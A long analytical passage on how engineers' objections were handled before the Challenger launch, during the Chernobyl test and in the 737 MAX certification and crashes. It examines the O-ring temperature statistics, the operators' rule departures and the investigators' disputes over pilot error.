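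The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin, because strong evidence would settle the decision whoever had to make the case. Thiokol had only one bad cold flight, a few bench tests and a plausible account of how the cold could do harm. Under the usual rule, the company had to show that the motor was safe, so inconclusive data meant waiting. Once the engineers had to show that it was unsafe, the same data meant launching, and the lack of tests on cold rings counted against them instead of against the launch. Boisjoly argues that Mulloy's description of the data as inconclusive should alone have stopped the launch.

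Richard Feynman told Boisjoly at the hearing that he could not have proved the seals would fail, because five of the six field joints had held. Boisjoly agreed that he had really been arguing that the risk was too high. Suppose, for illustration, that each joint had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing. Any particular joint would probably hold, but the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 per cent. Even at that level of danger, an engineer who had to prove that a joint would fail would lose the argument.

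In Mulloy's defence, Thiokol had already certified the boosters, and a person who wants a new rule normally has to argue for it. But no shuttle had flown with rings anywhere near 29°F, so past success gave little support for flying at that temperature. During the caucus, McDonald raised the 40°F qualification limit with Mulloy at Kennedy. Mulloy replied that it applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which would be 55°F. Under that reading the limit did nothing to protect the rings, and McDonald called it asinine, because so large a mass of propellant would barely cool even after hours of extreme cold.

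Thiokol still had a veto. Hardy had said he would not launch against its advice, and Mason knew the company was in effect making the decision. Lund could have answered only that he could not show the motor was safe. Once he accepted that he had to prove the danger, Marshall's managers did not need to order him to do anything.

### Dissent that stopped at the proper channel

Boisjoly told the Commission that he accepted management's right to hear an engineer's advice and then decide. He had argued as hard as he could and saw no point in doing more. He was still in the room when Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed. After the call he wrote in his notebook that he hoped the launch would not end in catastrophe.

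McDonald, at Kennedy, went further and told Mulloy and Reinartz that if something went wrong, he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. He also warned them about ice on the launch pad and rough seas where ships were to recover the boosters. At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, and told him about the ships but did not mention the O-rings, because he thought his own level of management had settled that issue.

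At about 5 a.m. Mulloy and Reinartz told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and resolved it. Lucas believed that Thiokol and Marshall were unanimous. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch.

An engineer can accept a manager's right to decide and still insist that more senior people hear about the disagreement. Boisjoly had no easy way to do this without contradicting his own company in front of its customer. Marshall's managers, who had listened to the engineers for two hours, could have asked them whether they had changed their minds and passed on any disagreement. A written dissent, sent up with the recommendation, would have left the managers free to decide but prevented them from reporting agreement. In June 1986 Thiokol promised something similar for the redesign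 of the joint, saying that engineers who disagreed with its final recommendation would be able to tell NASA directly.

### Objections at Boeing and the FAA

Objections at Boeing and the FAA were scattered over several years, and only one clearly concerned the fault behind both crashes. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor. Boeing kept the single-sensor design. John Hamilton, the chief engineer of its airliner division, later defended the choice before Congress, saying that one sensor met the reliability requirements for the hazard rating Boeing had given MCAS. That rating relied on the assumption that pilots would respond quickly.

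Curtis Ewbank, who had worked on the MAX's cockpit systems, filed an internal ethics complaint in 2019, after the second crash. He wrote that managers had rejected synthetic airspeed, the additional check on faulty sensors, because of its cost and its possible effect on pilot training. It might have detected the false sensor readings, but it would have stopped MCAS only if Boeing had connected the two systems. Ewbank said nobody could be certain it would have prevented the crashes.

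In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, asked the head of the 737 programme, Scott Campbell, to halt the production line. He worried that tired employees, working out of sequence to catch up, would make dangerous mistakes. When they met in July, Pierson told Campbell that the military would have stopped for less. By Pierson's account, Campbell replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Pierson has argued that factory defects may have contributed to the crashes, and Boeing has denied any link. The faulty vane on the Lion Air flight was a replacement that another company had repaired and miscalibrated, which counts against a factory defect in that part. Pierson could describe conditions that cause mistakes but could not point to a particular dangerous aircraft, so he was in much the same position as Thiokol's engineers.

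FAA specialists wanted Boeing to protect the MAX's rudder cables better, because fragments from a bursting engine could cut them. Boeing argued that changing the design so late would be impractical, and FAA managers sided with the company. They also overruled specialists who objected to the lightning protection on Boeing's 787. Neither dispute was related to the MAX crashes, but both lend some support to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's view that the FAA suffered from "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. With MCAS, the trouble seems to have started earlier, because FAA specialists who did not know how powerful the software had become had little reason to object to it.

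## What the O-ring temperature data showed

The two sides on the telephone that night had argued from two flights. The January 1985 flight, with its O-rings at 53°F, had the worst blow-by (gas leaking past the rings) in any field joint. On the October 1985 flight, gas got past two rings at 75°F. Because leaks had occurred at both temperatures, temperature seemed to make no difference. Thiokol's fax approving the launch called the temperature data "not conclusive on predicting primary O-ring blowby", according to Cherry's teaching handout *Challenger*.

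The January leak was worse than the October one. In January the gas turned the grease behind the rings jet black, over arcs of 80 and 110 degrees around the two joints. In October the soot was light grey and covered 30 to 40 degrees, according to Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002), whose paper defends the engineers. Still, two flights are a weak basis for a trend, and NASA had flown 22 others.

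### The launches without damage

Before *Challenger*'s last launch, seven shuttle flights had come back with damage or heating in a field joint. Their joint temperatures were 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, which looks like a fairly even spread. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that managers had compared only flights with damage. That comparison can't show how often cold launches led to damage, because it leaves out the flights without damage.

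The Commission's table includes them. The version below covers the field joints on 23 of the 24 earlier flights, because the boosters from the other flight, in 1982, sank.

| Joint temperature at launch | Launches | Launches with damage or heating | What inspectors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53°F | 1 | 1 | Erosion and blow-by in two joints; heat on one secondary ring |
| 57°F | 1 | 1 | Erosion in one joint |
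| 58°F | 1 | 1 | Erosion in one joint |
| 63°F | 1 | 1 | Heat on one ring, without erosion |
| 66–68°F | 6 | 0 | No damage |
| 70°F | 4 | 2 | Erosion in one joint on each of two flights |
| 72–73°F | 2 | 0 | No damage |
| 75°F | 2 | 1 | Blow-by in two joints, without erosion |
| 76–81°F | 5 | 0 | No damage |

All four launches at 63°F or below had damage or heating, compared with three of the 19 at 66°F or above. The Commission's text gives three of 20 for the warmer launches, apparently because it counts the flight whose boosters sank. Simonoff (1999), a statistician's teaching handout, lists slightly different temperatures for two of the warmer flights, but the counts are the same.

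If temperature made no difference, the four cold launches would be a random draw from the 23, of which seven had damage or heating. The chance that all four would be among those seven is 7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20, or about 0.4 per cent.

That result depends heavily on the flight at 63°F. Hot gas had found a path through the putty and heated a ring, but it had not eroded the ring or leaked past it. The Commission counted excessive heating as "thermal distress", along with erosion and blow-by, but leaving it out would also be reasonable. If it is left out, six flights had damage, including three of the four cold ones. There are 8,855 ways to pick four launches from 23, and 355 of them include at least three of the six. The probability of getting such a pattern by chance is then about 4 per cent, ten times the earlier figure.

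The dividing line between 63 and 66°F also makes the result look stronger than it is, because it was chosen after looking at the data. A test that ranks all 23 launches by temperature, with the 63°F flight counted, gives about a 2 per cent chance of a pattern at least this strong if temperature had no effect. These figures would not prove a temperature effect to a sceptic, but they make it hard to claim that the flight history showed no sign of one.

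### The leak check and the nozzle joints

All four cold launches came after NASA had raised the pressure of the field-joint leak check to 200 psi, which was enough to blow holes in the putty. Junker (1998), another statistics handout, raises the possibility that the higher pressure caused more of the damage. If so, the cold flights might have shown more damage only because they came late in the programme.

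Comparing only the 15 flights checked at 200 psi removes that difference. Damage or heating occurred on all four of the cold ones and on two of the 11 warm ones. The chance of this pattern, if temperature made no difference, is about 1 per cent, or 8 per cent if the 63°F flight doesn't count. All 15 flights also used the newer putty, so the change of putty can't explain the pattern either. The evidence for temperature survives, though it is thinner. (The Commission wrote that more than half of the flights after the change had field-joint damage, but its table shows six of 15.)

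Anyone who had looked at all the booster's joints together would have seen a much weaker link with temperature. In the same table, the nozzle joints had damage or heating on all four cold flights but also on nine of the 19 warm ones. Ten of the warm flights had damage or heating in at least one kind of joint. Thiokol's engineers had good reason to treat the field joints separately, since those joints opened further under pressure. But they had spent 1985 dealing with nozzle joints that burned whatever the temperature, and this must have made the effect of temperature harder to spot.

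### The bench test

The engineers also had laboratory evidence that cold slowed the rings. In early 1985, after the January flight, Arnold Thompson put a length of O-ring in a grooved metal plate and squeezed it by 0.040 inches with a second plate. Once the plates and ring reached the chosen temperature, he pulled the plates apart by 0.030 inches, roughly as far and as fast as a field joint opened in flight.

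At 100°F the rubber sprang back quickly enough to stay in contact with both plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the test ended.

The plates lacked the gas pressure that pushed the rings into place in a real motor, so the test could not show when a joint would leak. Taken literally, its results would be alarming even for a warm day, because a joint opened fully in about 0.6 seconds, yet most flights near 75°F came back with no blow-by in the field joints. The test did show that a cold ring could do very little by itself and depended on the gas arriving in time and from the right direction.

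Robison and colleagues also take seriously the cool-weather ground firings that caused no blow-by, because a motor strapped down on its side bounces, sags out of round and strains its joints throughout the burn. But the repairs to the putty before those firings may have mattered more than the bouncing.

Marshall already knew all of this by 27 January. In February 1985 Thiokol had told Marshall's managers that low temperature "enhanced probability of blow-by", and in August it sent them the bench results in a letter. No one mentioned temperature at the top-level readiness review that followed the February briefing.

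### Estimating the risk at 31°F

The best-known statistical analysis of the flights came from Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, who published *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* in 1989. They used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the probability of a yes-or-no event changes with some other quantity. If *p* is the probability of damage and *T* is the temperature, the method assumes that

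ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bT*

and finds the values of *a* and *b* that best fit the record. A simple version, which asks only whether each of the 23 flights had any damage or heating, gives *a* ≈ 15.04 and *b* ≈ −0.232. The odds of damage then rise by about a quarter for every degree of cooling. The estimated probability is 9 per cent at 75°F, about even at 65°F and 94 per cent at 53°F. At 31°F, the temperature the Commission's table gives for *Challenger*'s joints, it is 99.96 per cent.

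Seven shuttle flights had already landed safely with O-ring damage, so Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley needed to estimate how likely damage was to lead to disaster. They combined their regression with a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the likelihood of each step from damage to catastrophe. They estimated that the probability of a field joint failing catastrophically was 13 per cent or more at 31°F. If the launch had waited until the joints reached 60°F, the probability would have been lower, at 2 per cent or more.

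If the 13 per cent estimate is about right, *Challenger* was likely to survive the launch, but the engineers were still right to oppose it. Even at 60°F, the estimated chance of losing the shuttle through these joints alone was 1 in 50, far worse than the 1 in 100,000 that NASA's managers quoted for all causes.

Both estimates are shaky, especially the one for 31°F, because that is 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight. Statisticians use the equation because it is convenient and often fits, not because it was derived from the physics of rubber. Another curve might fit the earlier flights, which ranged from 53 to 81°F, just as well and give a very different estimate at 31°F. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, uses the shuttle as one example of how analysts understate their uncertainty by choosing the model that seems to fit best and treating it as correct.

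Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, call the step to 31°F an "enormous extrapolation" and consider logistic regression unsuited to it. They propose combining the flight record with expert judgement of how strongly cold affects the rings. In January 1986 the obvious experts were Thiokol's seal engineers, who had seen the bench results and opposed the launch. The engineers could not quantify the danger either, but they knew it grew as the temperature fell. Nothing in the tests suggested that a ring that was sluggish at 50°F would do better at 31°F.

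### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

Edward Tufte, a writer on the display of data, blamed the engineers' charts. In *Visual Explanations* (1997) he argued that the engineers had the right theory but failed to show the evidence for it. By his count they sent 13 charts, none of which plotted damage against temperature, and left out 92 per cent of the temperature data. He also thought it was a mistake to concentrate on blow-by. The October flight at 75°F had blow-by but no erosion, so Marshall could not have used that flight against them if they had talked about erosion.

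Tufte drew the chart he thought the engineers should have sent. It plotted each flight's combined score for erosion, heating and blow-by against temperature. The flight at 53°F scored 11, and the one at 75°F scored four. He wrote that if the engineers had produced this chart, "no one would have dared" to launch in such cold. Others repeated the claim with even less caution. The software designer Tog wrote in *From Tog on Software Design* that the chart would have saved the astronauts.

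Robison and colleagues answer that the engineers couldn't have drawn that chart. They knew the ring temperatures for only two flights, at 53 and 75°F. In September 1985 Boisjoly had asked for the air temperature at every launch, among other data, and received none of it. Air temperatures would not have been enough, because a ring warms and cools more slowly than the air. The flight with the worst damage had rings at 53°F, but the air at lift-off was 64°F, so a chart based on air temperature would have put it close to several undamaged flights.

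Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, and the paper has errors. It attributes the nozzle ring that burned 0.171 inches deep to the October flight, but the Commission traced it to an April flight. It also accuses Tufte of mixing air and ring temperatures, but his figures appear to be the ones the Commission labels as joint temperatures. Tufte's account does support the paper on what the engineers knew, since he too found only those two flight temperatures in their charts.

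This also casts doubt on a common version of the story, in which the people on the call studied a plot of the seven damaged flights. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley wrote that the plot played an important role in the discussion, and that its U shape led people to conclude that temperature had no effect. If the engineers had only two of the seven temperatures, it was probably a later reconstruction. The participants made the same mistake with fewer points. (As Cherry observes, the U shape itself hung on a single ring: with one damaged ring instead of two on the 75°F flight, readers might have seen the trend.)

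The engineers also had a reason to focus on blow-by, since they feared that cold would stop the rings from sealing at all. The full flight record would have helped them little with this, because only two flights had blow-by in a field joint, one of the four cold flights and one of the 19 warm ones. If temperature had no effect, at least one of the two would still be a cold flight about a third of the time. Tufte's chart is more persuasive because it also includes erosion and heating, which were more common but were not quite what worried the engineers.

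His confidence that the chart would have stopped the launch therefore seems misplaced. The chart would have been a good answer to Mulloy's claim that he saw no clear link with temperature. But it showed damage, which NASA had already decided was acceptable, and a manager could have replied that every one of those shuttles had returned safely.

NASA could have assembled the temperatures long before that night, as the Commission did within months of the accident, but it had little interest in such work. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying that "Statistics don't count for anything". Even on 27 January, somebody could have asked for the other 22 temperatures. Working them out would have taken time, because each depended on how long the shuttle had stood on the pad and in what weather. A day's delay could have been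 long enough to get at least some of them, though Jerry Mason had thought it would bring no new information.

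## How the Chernobyl test went ahead after its conditions had changed

The Chernobyl staff departed from their test plan in small steps over about 24 hours, and at most of those steps nobody in the control room understood how the change would affect the reactor. Thiokol's managers, by contrast, heard the objection to launching *Challenger* before they overruled it.

### The day of 25 April

The staff began reducing Unit 4's power at 01:06 on 25 April. By 04:00 the reactor was producing about 1,600 megawatts of heat, half its maximum, and they held it near that level while they measured vibrations in the turbines. Xenon built up, as it does after any large cut in power, so they withdrew control rods to compensate. The operating reactivity margin fell from 31 standard rods at the start to 13.2 by 07:10.

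The procedures required an immediate shutdown when the margin fell to 15. The staff kept the reactor running, and the margin did not recover to 15 until about 13:30. The Soviet commission whose report the IAEA published alongside its own assumed the staff broke the rule deliberately. The staff had some excuse, because the computer program that calculated the margin left out 12 of the rods, and the procedures did not say what to do when the calculation was unreliable. A shutdown would have cut off the unit's electricity supply, and xenon would have prevented a restart for some time. It would also have ruled out the test, which needed steam for the turbine. The commission concluded that this violation did not contribute to the accident.

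At 14:00 the staff disconnected the emergency cooling system, as the test programme required, to keep its water out of the reactor's cooling circuit. At about the same time the controller of the Kiev grid asked them to postpone the test and keep generating. They agreed, and ran the reactor at half power until 23:10 with the emergency cooling still disconnected. The grid needed the electricity, but the staff could have reconnected the cooling during the delay with only some work on hand-operated valves. The lack of emergency cooling made no difference to the accident, but the IAEA took the long disconnection as a sign that the plant regarded its safety systems "rather lightly".

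### Xenon and the nine-hour delay

The measurements suggest that the nine-hour delay made the reactor easier to control, although a common explanation of the disaster is that xenon accumulated during the delay and made control harder. The IAEA's 1992 report partly supports that explanation, since it blames the staff's difficulties on the earlier running at half power as well as the later drop. But after a cut in power, xenon increases for some hours and then declines, as the iodine left over from the higher power runs out. The margin rose to 16.8 rods by 15:20 and 26 by 23:10. In a simulation by a second group of Soviet experts, whose report the IAEA also published, the margin was almost back to its starting value by 22:00. If the staff had gone ahead at 14:00, they would have started the next power cut with a margin of about 15 or 16 rods instead of 26.

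The dangerous xenon came from that second cut, which began at 23:10, and from the collapse in power that followed. The delay may also have done harm by leaving the test to a night shift that, according to many popular accounts, had not prepared for it. According to Muellner, the Soviet commission found that the crew's training and experience met the standards of the time, but this doesn't show that anyone had briefed them on this test. But Anatoly Dyatlov, who had designed the test programme, was with them.

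### The fall to 30 megawatts

At 00:05 on 26 April the reactor was at 720 megawatts, within the range of 700 to 1,000 planned for the test. Holding it there would have had no drawbacks, but the staff continued to reduce the power. The Soviet chronologies contain no explanation for this. The commission thought the accident might not have happened if the test had started at 700 megawatts, but nobody had done the calculations to check.

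At 00:28, with the power at about 500 megawatts, an operator switched from the automatic system that controlled power in separate regions of the core to one that controlled total power. The power fell to about 30 megawatts, less than 1 per cent of the maximum. The IAEA's first report on the accident, INSAG-1 (1986), attributed the fall to an operator's error. Dyatlov later told the IAEA's advisory group that the control system had not worked properly. The Soviet commission wrote in one place that the operator had been too slow to correct an imbalance in the controls, and in another that the cause was unknown.

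This was the best moment to abandon the test. Maintenance was due anyway, so the plant would have lost only the test result, and the xenon could have decayed during the repairs.

The rules were unclear about whether the staff could raise the power again. They could do so after a partial reduction. The rules defined a reduction to zero as a "short term shutdown", and after a shutdown from below half power, the staff could restart only if the margin had been at least 30 rods beforehand. It had been 26 at 23:10. The procedures did not specify whether "zero" referred to the heat output, which was still about 30 megawatts, or to the power measured by counting neutrons, which the instruments recorded as zero for about five minutes. Under the stricter reading, the staff had no right to continue, but the commission found the instructions too contradictory to settle the matter.

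### Who wanted to continue?

In a popular version of the story, Dyatlov forced a reluctant young operator, Leonid Toptunov, to raise the power. The Soviet commission's report attributed the decision to the staff as a group, so it doesn't settle whether Dyatlov forced him. Toptunov and the shift supervisor, Aleksandr Akimov, died of radiation sickness within three weeks. Dyatlov survived and published his account, but he had gone to prison for his part in the accident and had an obvious interest in how people judged the decision.

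Other testimony also calls for caution. The second group of Soviet experts compared the staff's written explanations with the instrument records and found some accounts of the order of events "highly inaccurate". People who had just lived through an explosion could easily make such mistakes without lying. But the instruments could not record who had argued for stopping, so there is little to check the testimony against on that question.

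### The last hour

After a pause of four or five minutes, the operators began to raise the power. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the xenon and the cooling of the graphite made this harder, as did reduced boiling, which left more liquid water in the core to absorb neutrons. The operators withdrew more rods and by 01:03 had steadied the reactor at 200 megawatts. They then switched on two more cooling pumps, as the test programme required. The extra flow reduced the steam further, so they had to withdraw still more rods.

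The staff had made an emergency shutdown dangerous by withdrawing the rods. The Soviet commission thought that from about 00:30 a shutdown would have damaged the core, although it wanted further studies to confirm this. If so, the staff could have used the emergency button safely for only a few minutes after the power fell. By 01:00, a worried operator who pressed it would probably have caused the accident earlier. The staff did not know this, so they would still have thought that abandoning the test meant losing only its result.

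They began the test at 01:23:04 by shutting off the steam to the turbine. For the next 36 seconds the pumps slowed as expected and the instruments showed nothing that required action. At 01:23:40 Toptunov pressed the emergency shutdown button on Akimov's order. Within three seconds the power had passed 530 megawatts and was still rising.

Accounts differ on why Akimov gave the order. The Soviet account presented in Vienna in 1986 suggested that rising power might have prompted it, but the recorded data show no rise before the button was pressed. The Soviet commission could not establish the reason, but its chairman, Nikolai Steinberg, was more definite when he later told Nuclear Engineering International that the test was complete and there had been no alarms. Dyatlov also wrote that the staff thought the test had gone to plan and that they could now shut the reactor down. The procedures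 support this explanation, because they listed the emergency button as one of two ordinary ways to finish a planned shutdown.

### What the operators did wrong

INSAG-1 blamed the accident on "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules", made worse by features of the reactor. The IAEA's 1992 revision, INSAG-7, put more of the blame on the design. The table compares the main criticisms from 1986 with what the IAEA and the Soviet commission later concluded.

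| Criticism in 1986 | Did it break a rule? | Did it matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Running the reactor below 700 megawatts | No, though the IAEA thought a rule should have forbidden it | Yes, the reactor was less stable at low power |
| Disconnecting the emergency cooling | Disputed: the chief engineer had authorised it, but the commission still counted it as a violation | No |
| Blocking the automatic shutdown that followed the loss of both turbines | No, the procedures called for this at low power | Probably not: the automatic shutdown would have triggered the same surge about half a minute earlier |
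| Weakening the protection against low water in the steam drums | Technically yes, but a second level of protection still worked | No |
| Running all eight main pumps | No, but the flow through some of them exceeded the limit | Disputed: the commission thought the extra flow had, if anything, hindered the surge |
| Letting the reactivity margin fall below 15 rods | Yes | Yes, more than the 1986 report recognised |

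The third criticism had been especially damaging to the operators because INSAG-1 claimed that the automatic shutdown would have saved the reactor. That claim no longer held once investigators took account of the positive scram effect, in which a shutdown could initially raise the reactor's power.

Some Soviet experts had doubted the case against the operators from the beginning. On 1 May 1986, five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute wrote to his director that the core's design, rather than the staff, was to blame. In June a scientific council reviewing the accident blamed it entirely on the staff's errors, despite calculations that pointed to the design.

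Steinberg was chief engineer at Chernobyl after the accident, so he may have sympathised with its operators. But the second Soviet report also listed the slow shutdown system and the positive scram effect among the reactor's faults, and its signatories included the heads of the institutes responsible for the reactor. The institute heads had good reason to prefer the old explanation, so their admission is more convincing than Steinberg's criticism.

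In 1992 the IAEA still criticised the operators severely, most of all for changing the test on the spot, without approval, when they knew the reactor was not in the planned condition. In its view they "did not stop and think". But the Soviet commission would not blame them for running the reactor below 700 megawatts. It pointed out that the procedures themselves required operators to reduce power to 200 or 300 megawatts after certain faults in the electricity supply. About an hour after such a reduction from full power, the margin could fall below 15 rods, and a shutdown could then cause a similar accident even if no one had departed from a test plan.

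Both arguments are sound. The commission's example shows that the reactor was dangerous even with a careful crew. But the staff's written plan specified at least 700 megawatts, and they had failed to reach that level. Even without knowing about the fault in the rods, they could have seen that the plan no longer applied and that somebody should reconsider it. Muellner found no evidence that another team would have acted differently, which makes the decision easier to understand but doesn't make it a better one.

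### Was anyone in a hurry?

The strongest evidence that time pressure mattered comes from the Soviet commission. It wrote that the industry's bonuses and penalties favoured electricity production over safety, and that this "played a role" when the test ran into difficulty. It also blamed a long-standing habit of reaching a set goal no matter what. That habit could explain why the staff continued, but the bonuses explain less because finishing the test would produce no extra electricity. Unit 4 was not supplying the grid for about half an hour before the test began.

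The staff's behaviour that night does not suggest they were rushing. They had already waited nine hours for the grid controller. Between 00:41 and 01:16 they disconnected the remaining turbine to measure its vibrations, which was not part of the test programme. They also blocked the automatic shutdown so that they could repeat the test if it failed. Blocking it suggests that they badly wanted a result before the unit closed, but were prepared to spend more time getting one. None of this is direct evidence that anyone in the control room felt short of time or that a superior was demanding a result.

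A simpler explanation is that they regarded the test as routine electrical work. Both Soviet reports criticised the plant for treating it as purely electrical when it changed the power supply to the reactor's pumps and interfered with safety systems. The staff had run similar tests before without an accident. The test was meant to measure how long a slowing turbine could power the pumps. The energy stored in the turbine depended on its speed, not on the reactor's power, so 200 megawatts would have seemed good enough to an electrical engineer.

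Treating the test as electrical also made it easier to leave out people who might have objected. According to the second Soviet report, the plant's procedures required the regulator's approval for any change affecting nuclear safety, though the first commission disagreed. Either way, staff who thought the test had nothing to do with nuclear safety would have seen little reason to seek approval.

This explanation accounts less well for the low reactivity margin, which concerned the running of the reactor. The IAEA thought that the operator probably knew the margin was falling but did not know its value. The calculation was slow, and nobody had a result in time for the test. The operators would have lost almost nothing by waiting for one. They would have learned from a reading of eight rods that the rules required a shutdown, but not that shutting down had become dangerous.

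## Pilot error or aircraft design after the Lion Air crash

The explanation for the crash of Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018 affected every other 737 MAX in service. If the crew had mishandled a fault that most pilots could handle, airlines could remind their pilots of the procedure and keep flying until Boeing improved the software. If the fault was too hard for ordinary crews, a reminder would not protect the next crew. Boeing and the FAA at first focused on the pilots, as Soviet officials had focused on the operators after Chernobyl.

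### Three flights with a false sensor reading

Pilots trim an aircraft by tilting the stabiliser until they no longer have to push or pull on the control column. In the 737 they normally do this with a thumb switch that runs an electric motor. If the stabiliser starts moving by itself, they follow the runaway-stabiliser checklist. They hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and the autothrottle (which sets engine power), and, if the movement continues, flip two cutout switches that disconnect the motor. They then trim with a hand-turned wheel.

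In an ordinary runaway the stabiliser moves continuously, but MCAS moved it in bursts of up to ten seconds and could resume five seconds after a pilot released the thumb switch. It activated only with the flaps retracted and the autopilot off.

On 28 October, a Lion Air crew dealt successfully with this fault on a flight from Bali to Jakarta, in the aircraft that crashed the next morning. Technicians had just fitted the miscalibrated vane on its left side, and it read about 21 degrees too high. At take-off the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, went off and kept going. The captain compared his instruments with the standby set, saw that his own were wrong and gave control to the first officer.

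After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped them work through the problem, and press reports later credited him with suggesting the cutout switches. The captain flipped them, restored the power, saw the movement return and flipped them again. The crew then trimmed by hand all the way to Jakarta. The captain recorded faulty airspeed and altitude readings in the aircraft's log, but not the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches. Technicians in Jakarta therefore left the vane in place, and the next crew did not know what had happened.

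On flight 610 the stick shaker went off again at take-off. The first officer searched for the checklist on unreliable airspeed while the captain flew. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and for several minutes the captain cancelled most of its effect with the thumb switch. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. Neither pilot used the cutout switches, and the stabiliser moved further towards nose-down until the aircraft dived into the sea.

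The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did use them, on 10 March 2019. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, described the flight in its comments on Ethiopia's report. The left stick shaker went off shortly after take-off, and within seven seconds both pilots' displays were probably showing warnings that the left and right airspeed and altitude readings differed. The captain tried twice to engage the autopilot, although the stall procedure called for disconnecting it. He asked, "What's going on?", but the first officer, who had about 300 hours of flying experience, did not answer.

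The autopilot engaged on the third attempt. Because of erroneous data from the faulty vane, it targeted a speed above the aircraft's limit of 340 knots and lowered the nose to reach it. It disconnected after 33 seconds. The erroneous data also caused the autothrottle to leave the engines at take-off power, and nobody reduced it.

When the flaps were fully in, MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain pulled back with a force of 100 to 125 pounds but trimmed with the thumb switch for only two seconds. During the second activation he trimmed for nine seconds, which cancelled that activation but not the first. The crew then flipped the cutout switches, less than a minute after the first activation. The aircraft was flying at 332 knots, and the captain still had to pull with 80 pounds of force.

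The crew now had to trim by hand at high speed, using a wheel that turns a long screw to tilt the stabiliser. While the captain pulled back to keep the nose up, air pressure on the tail pushed against the screw and made the wheel hard to turn. This pressure grows roughly with the square of speed, so at the 375 knots the aircraft later reached, it was more than double its value at 250. Pilots can relieve the load by easing off the column and turning the wheel while the nose drops, but they need height to do it. The crew were only about 1,500 feet (460 metres) above the airport when they cut power to the electric trim motor.

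The first officer reported that he could not trim by hand. More than two minutes after cutting power to the electric trim, the crew apparently restored it and made two brief nose-up corrections. MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived.

### What the investigators concluded

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee published its final report in October 2019. According to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), the committee treated Boeing as the catalyst but held that the crash would not have happened without other factors. Five of the report's nine contributing factors concerned Boeing. The company wrongly assumed that pilots would respond quickly, designed MCAS to rely on one vane, and used the assumption to justify that design. It also gave pilots no guidance on MCAS and delivered the aircraft without a working alert for disagreement between the vanes.

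Boeing had known about the missing alert since August 2017. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft whose buyers had also paid for an optional gauge, and fewer than one in five aircraft had one. Boeing planned to correct the error in 2020 and didn't tell the FAA or its customers about it until after the crash. A working alert might have led Lion Air's technicians to the faulty vane.

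Three of the other factors concerned maintenance and records: the repair shop's miscalibration, a test that technicians may not have carried out properly when they installed the vane, and the incomplete log entry after the flight from Bali. The ninth was that flight 610's crew had not managed the alerts, the repeated MCAS activations and the radio calls. Both pilots had shown similar weaknesses in training.

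Ethiopia's investigators published their final report in December 2022 and named MCAS as the only probable cause. The flight-tracking site Flightradar24 noted that the contributing factors they listed concerned the aircraft's software and certification and Boeing's training material, but not the crew's actions. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the BEA had asked for a fuller analysis of the crew. Under international rules, Ethiopia could either amend its report or attach their comments. It had not included the NTSB's comments, so the NTSB (2022) took what it called the "unusual step" of publishing them itself.

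Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes the NTSB's view that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures that existed at the time. The BEA wanted to add contributing factors, including the captain's insistence on using the autopilot, insufficient trimming and the failure to reduce thrust. It also criticised the airline for sending out new information on MCAS only through a document system that could not show whether pilots had understood it.

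All three countries had commercial interests to protect. Boeing is based in the United States, the Ethiopian state owns Ethiopian Airlines, and Boeing's rival Airbus is based in France. France's BEA therefore had little reason to shield Boeing, which makes its criticism of the crew harder to dismiss.

The agencies also disagreed about why the vane had failed. Ethiopia's investigators blamed electrical faults present since the aircraft was built. The NTSB (2023) blamed an impact, most likely with a bird. The BEA agreed, citing wind-tunnel tests and analysis by the sensor's manufacturer. Ethiopia had received those results in September 2019.

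A bird strike would clear Boeing of having built a faulty sensor circuit, but it would make the design of MCAS look worse. Good maintenance and sound wiring can't prevent bird strikes. MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly after losing one exposed vane, so it needed more protection than maintenance could provide.

### Airmanship

William Langewiesche, a writer and former professional pilot, made the best-known case against the crews in *What Really Brought Down the Boeing 737 Max?*, an essay for The New York Times Magazine in September 2019. He argued that both crews lacked airmanship, a practised feel for flying that lets a pilot control an aircraft when its automation fails. In his view, a competent crew would have slowed down, trimmed against the movement and switched off the electric trim. He linked this lack of airmanship to the rapid growth of airlines that trained pilots to follow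 routines and gave them little practice in flying by hand.

Much of what happened supports his view. The crew from Bali landed safely without knowing what MCAS was, and flight 610's captain kept the aircraft flying for several minutes with the thumb switch. Reducing thrust on flight 302 would have been sensible whatever the pilots knew about the software.

But the crew from Bali had an extra pilot, and on the other two flights the pilots faced several false warnings before MCAS activated. Two of flight 302's warnings called for different responses, because pilots lower the nose to recover from a stall but hold it ten degrees up under the checklist for unreliable airspeed when the flaps are out. A very good crew might have realised at once that one bad sensor was causing all the problems. But Boeing had assumed a response within four seconds, and the NTSB (2019) asked the FAA to address how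 manufacturers account for multiple alerts when they make such assumptions.

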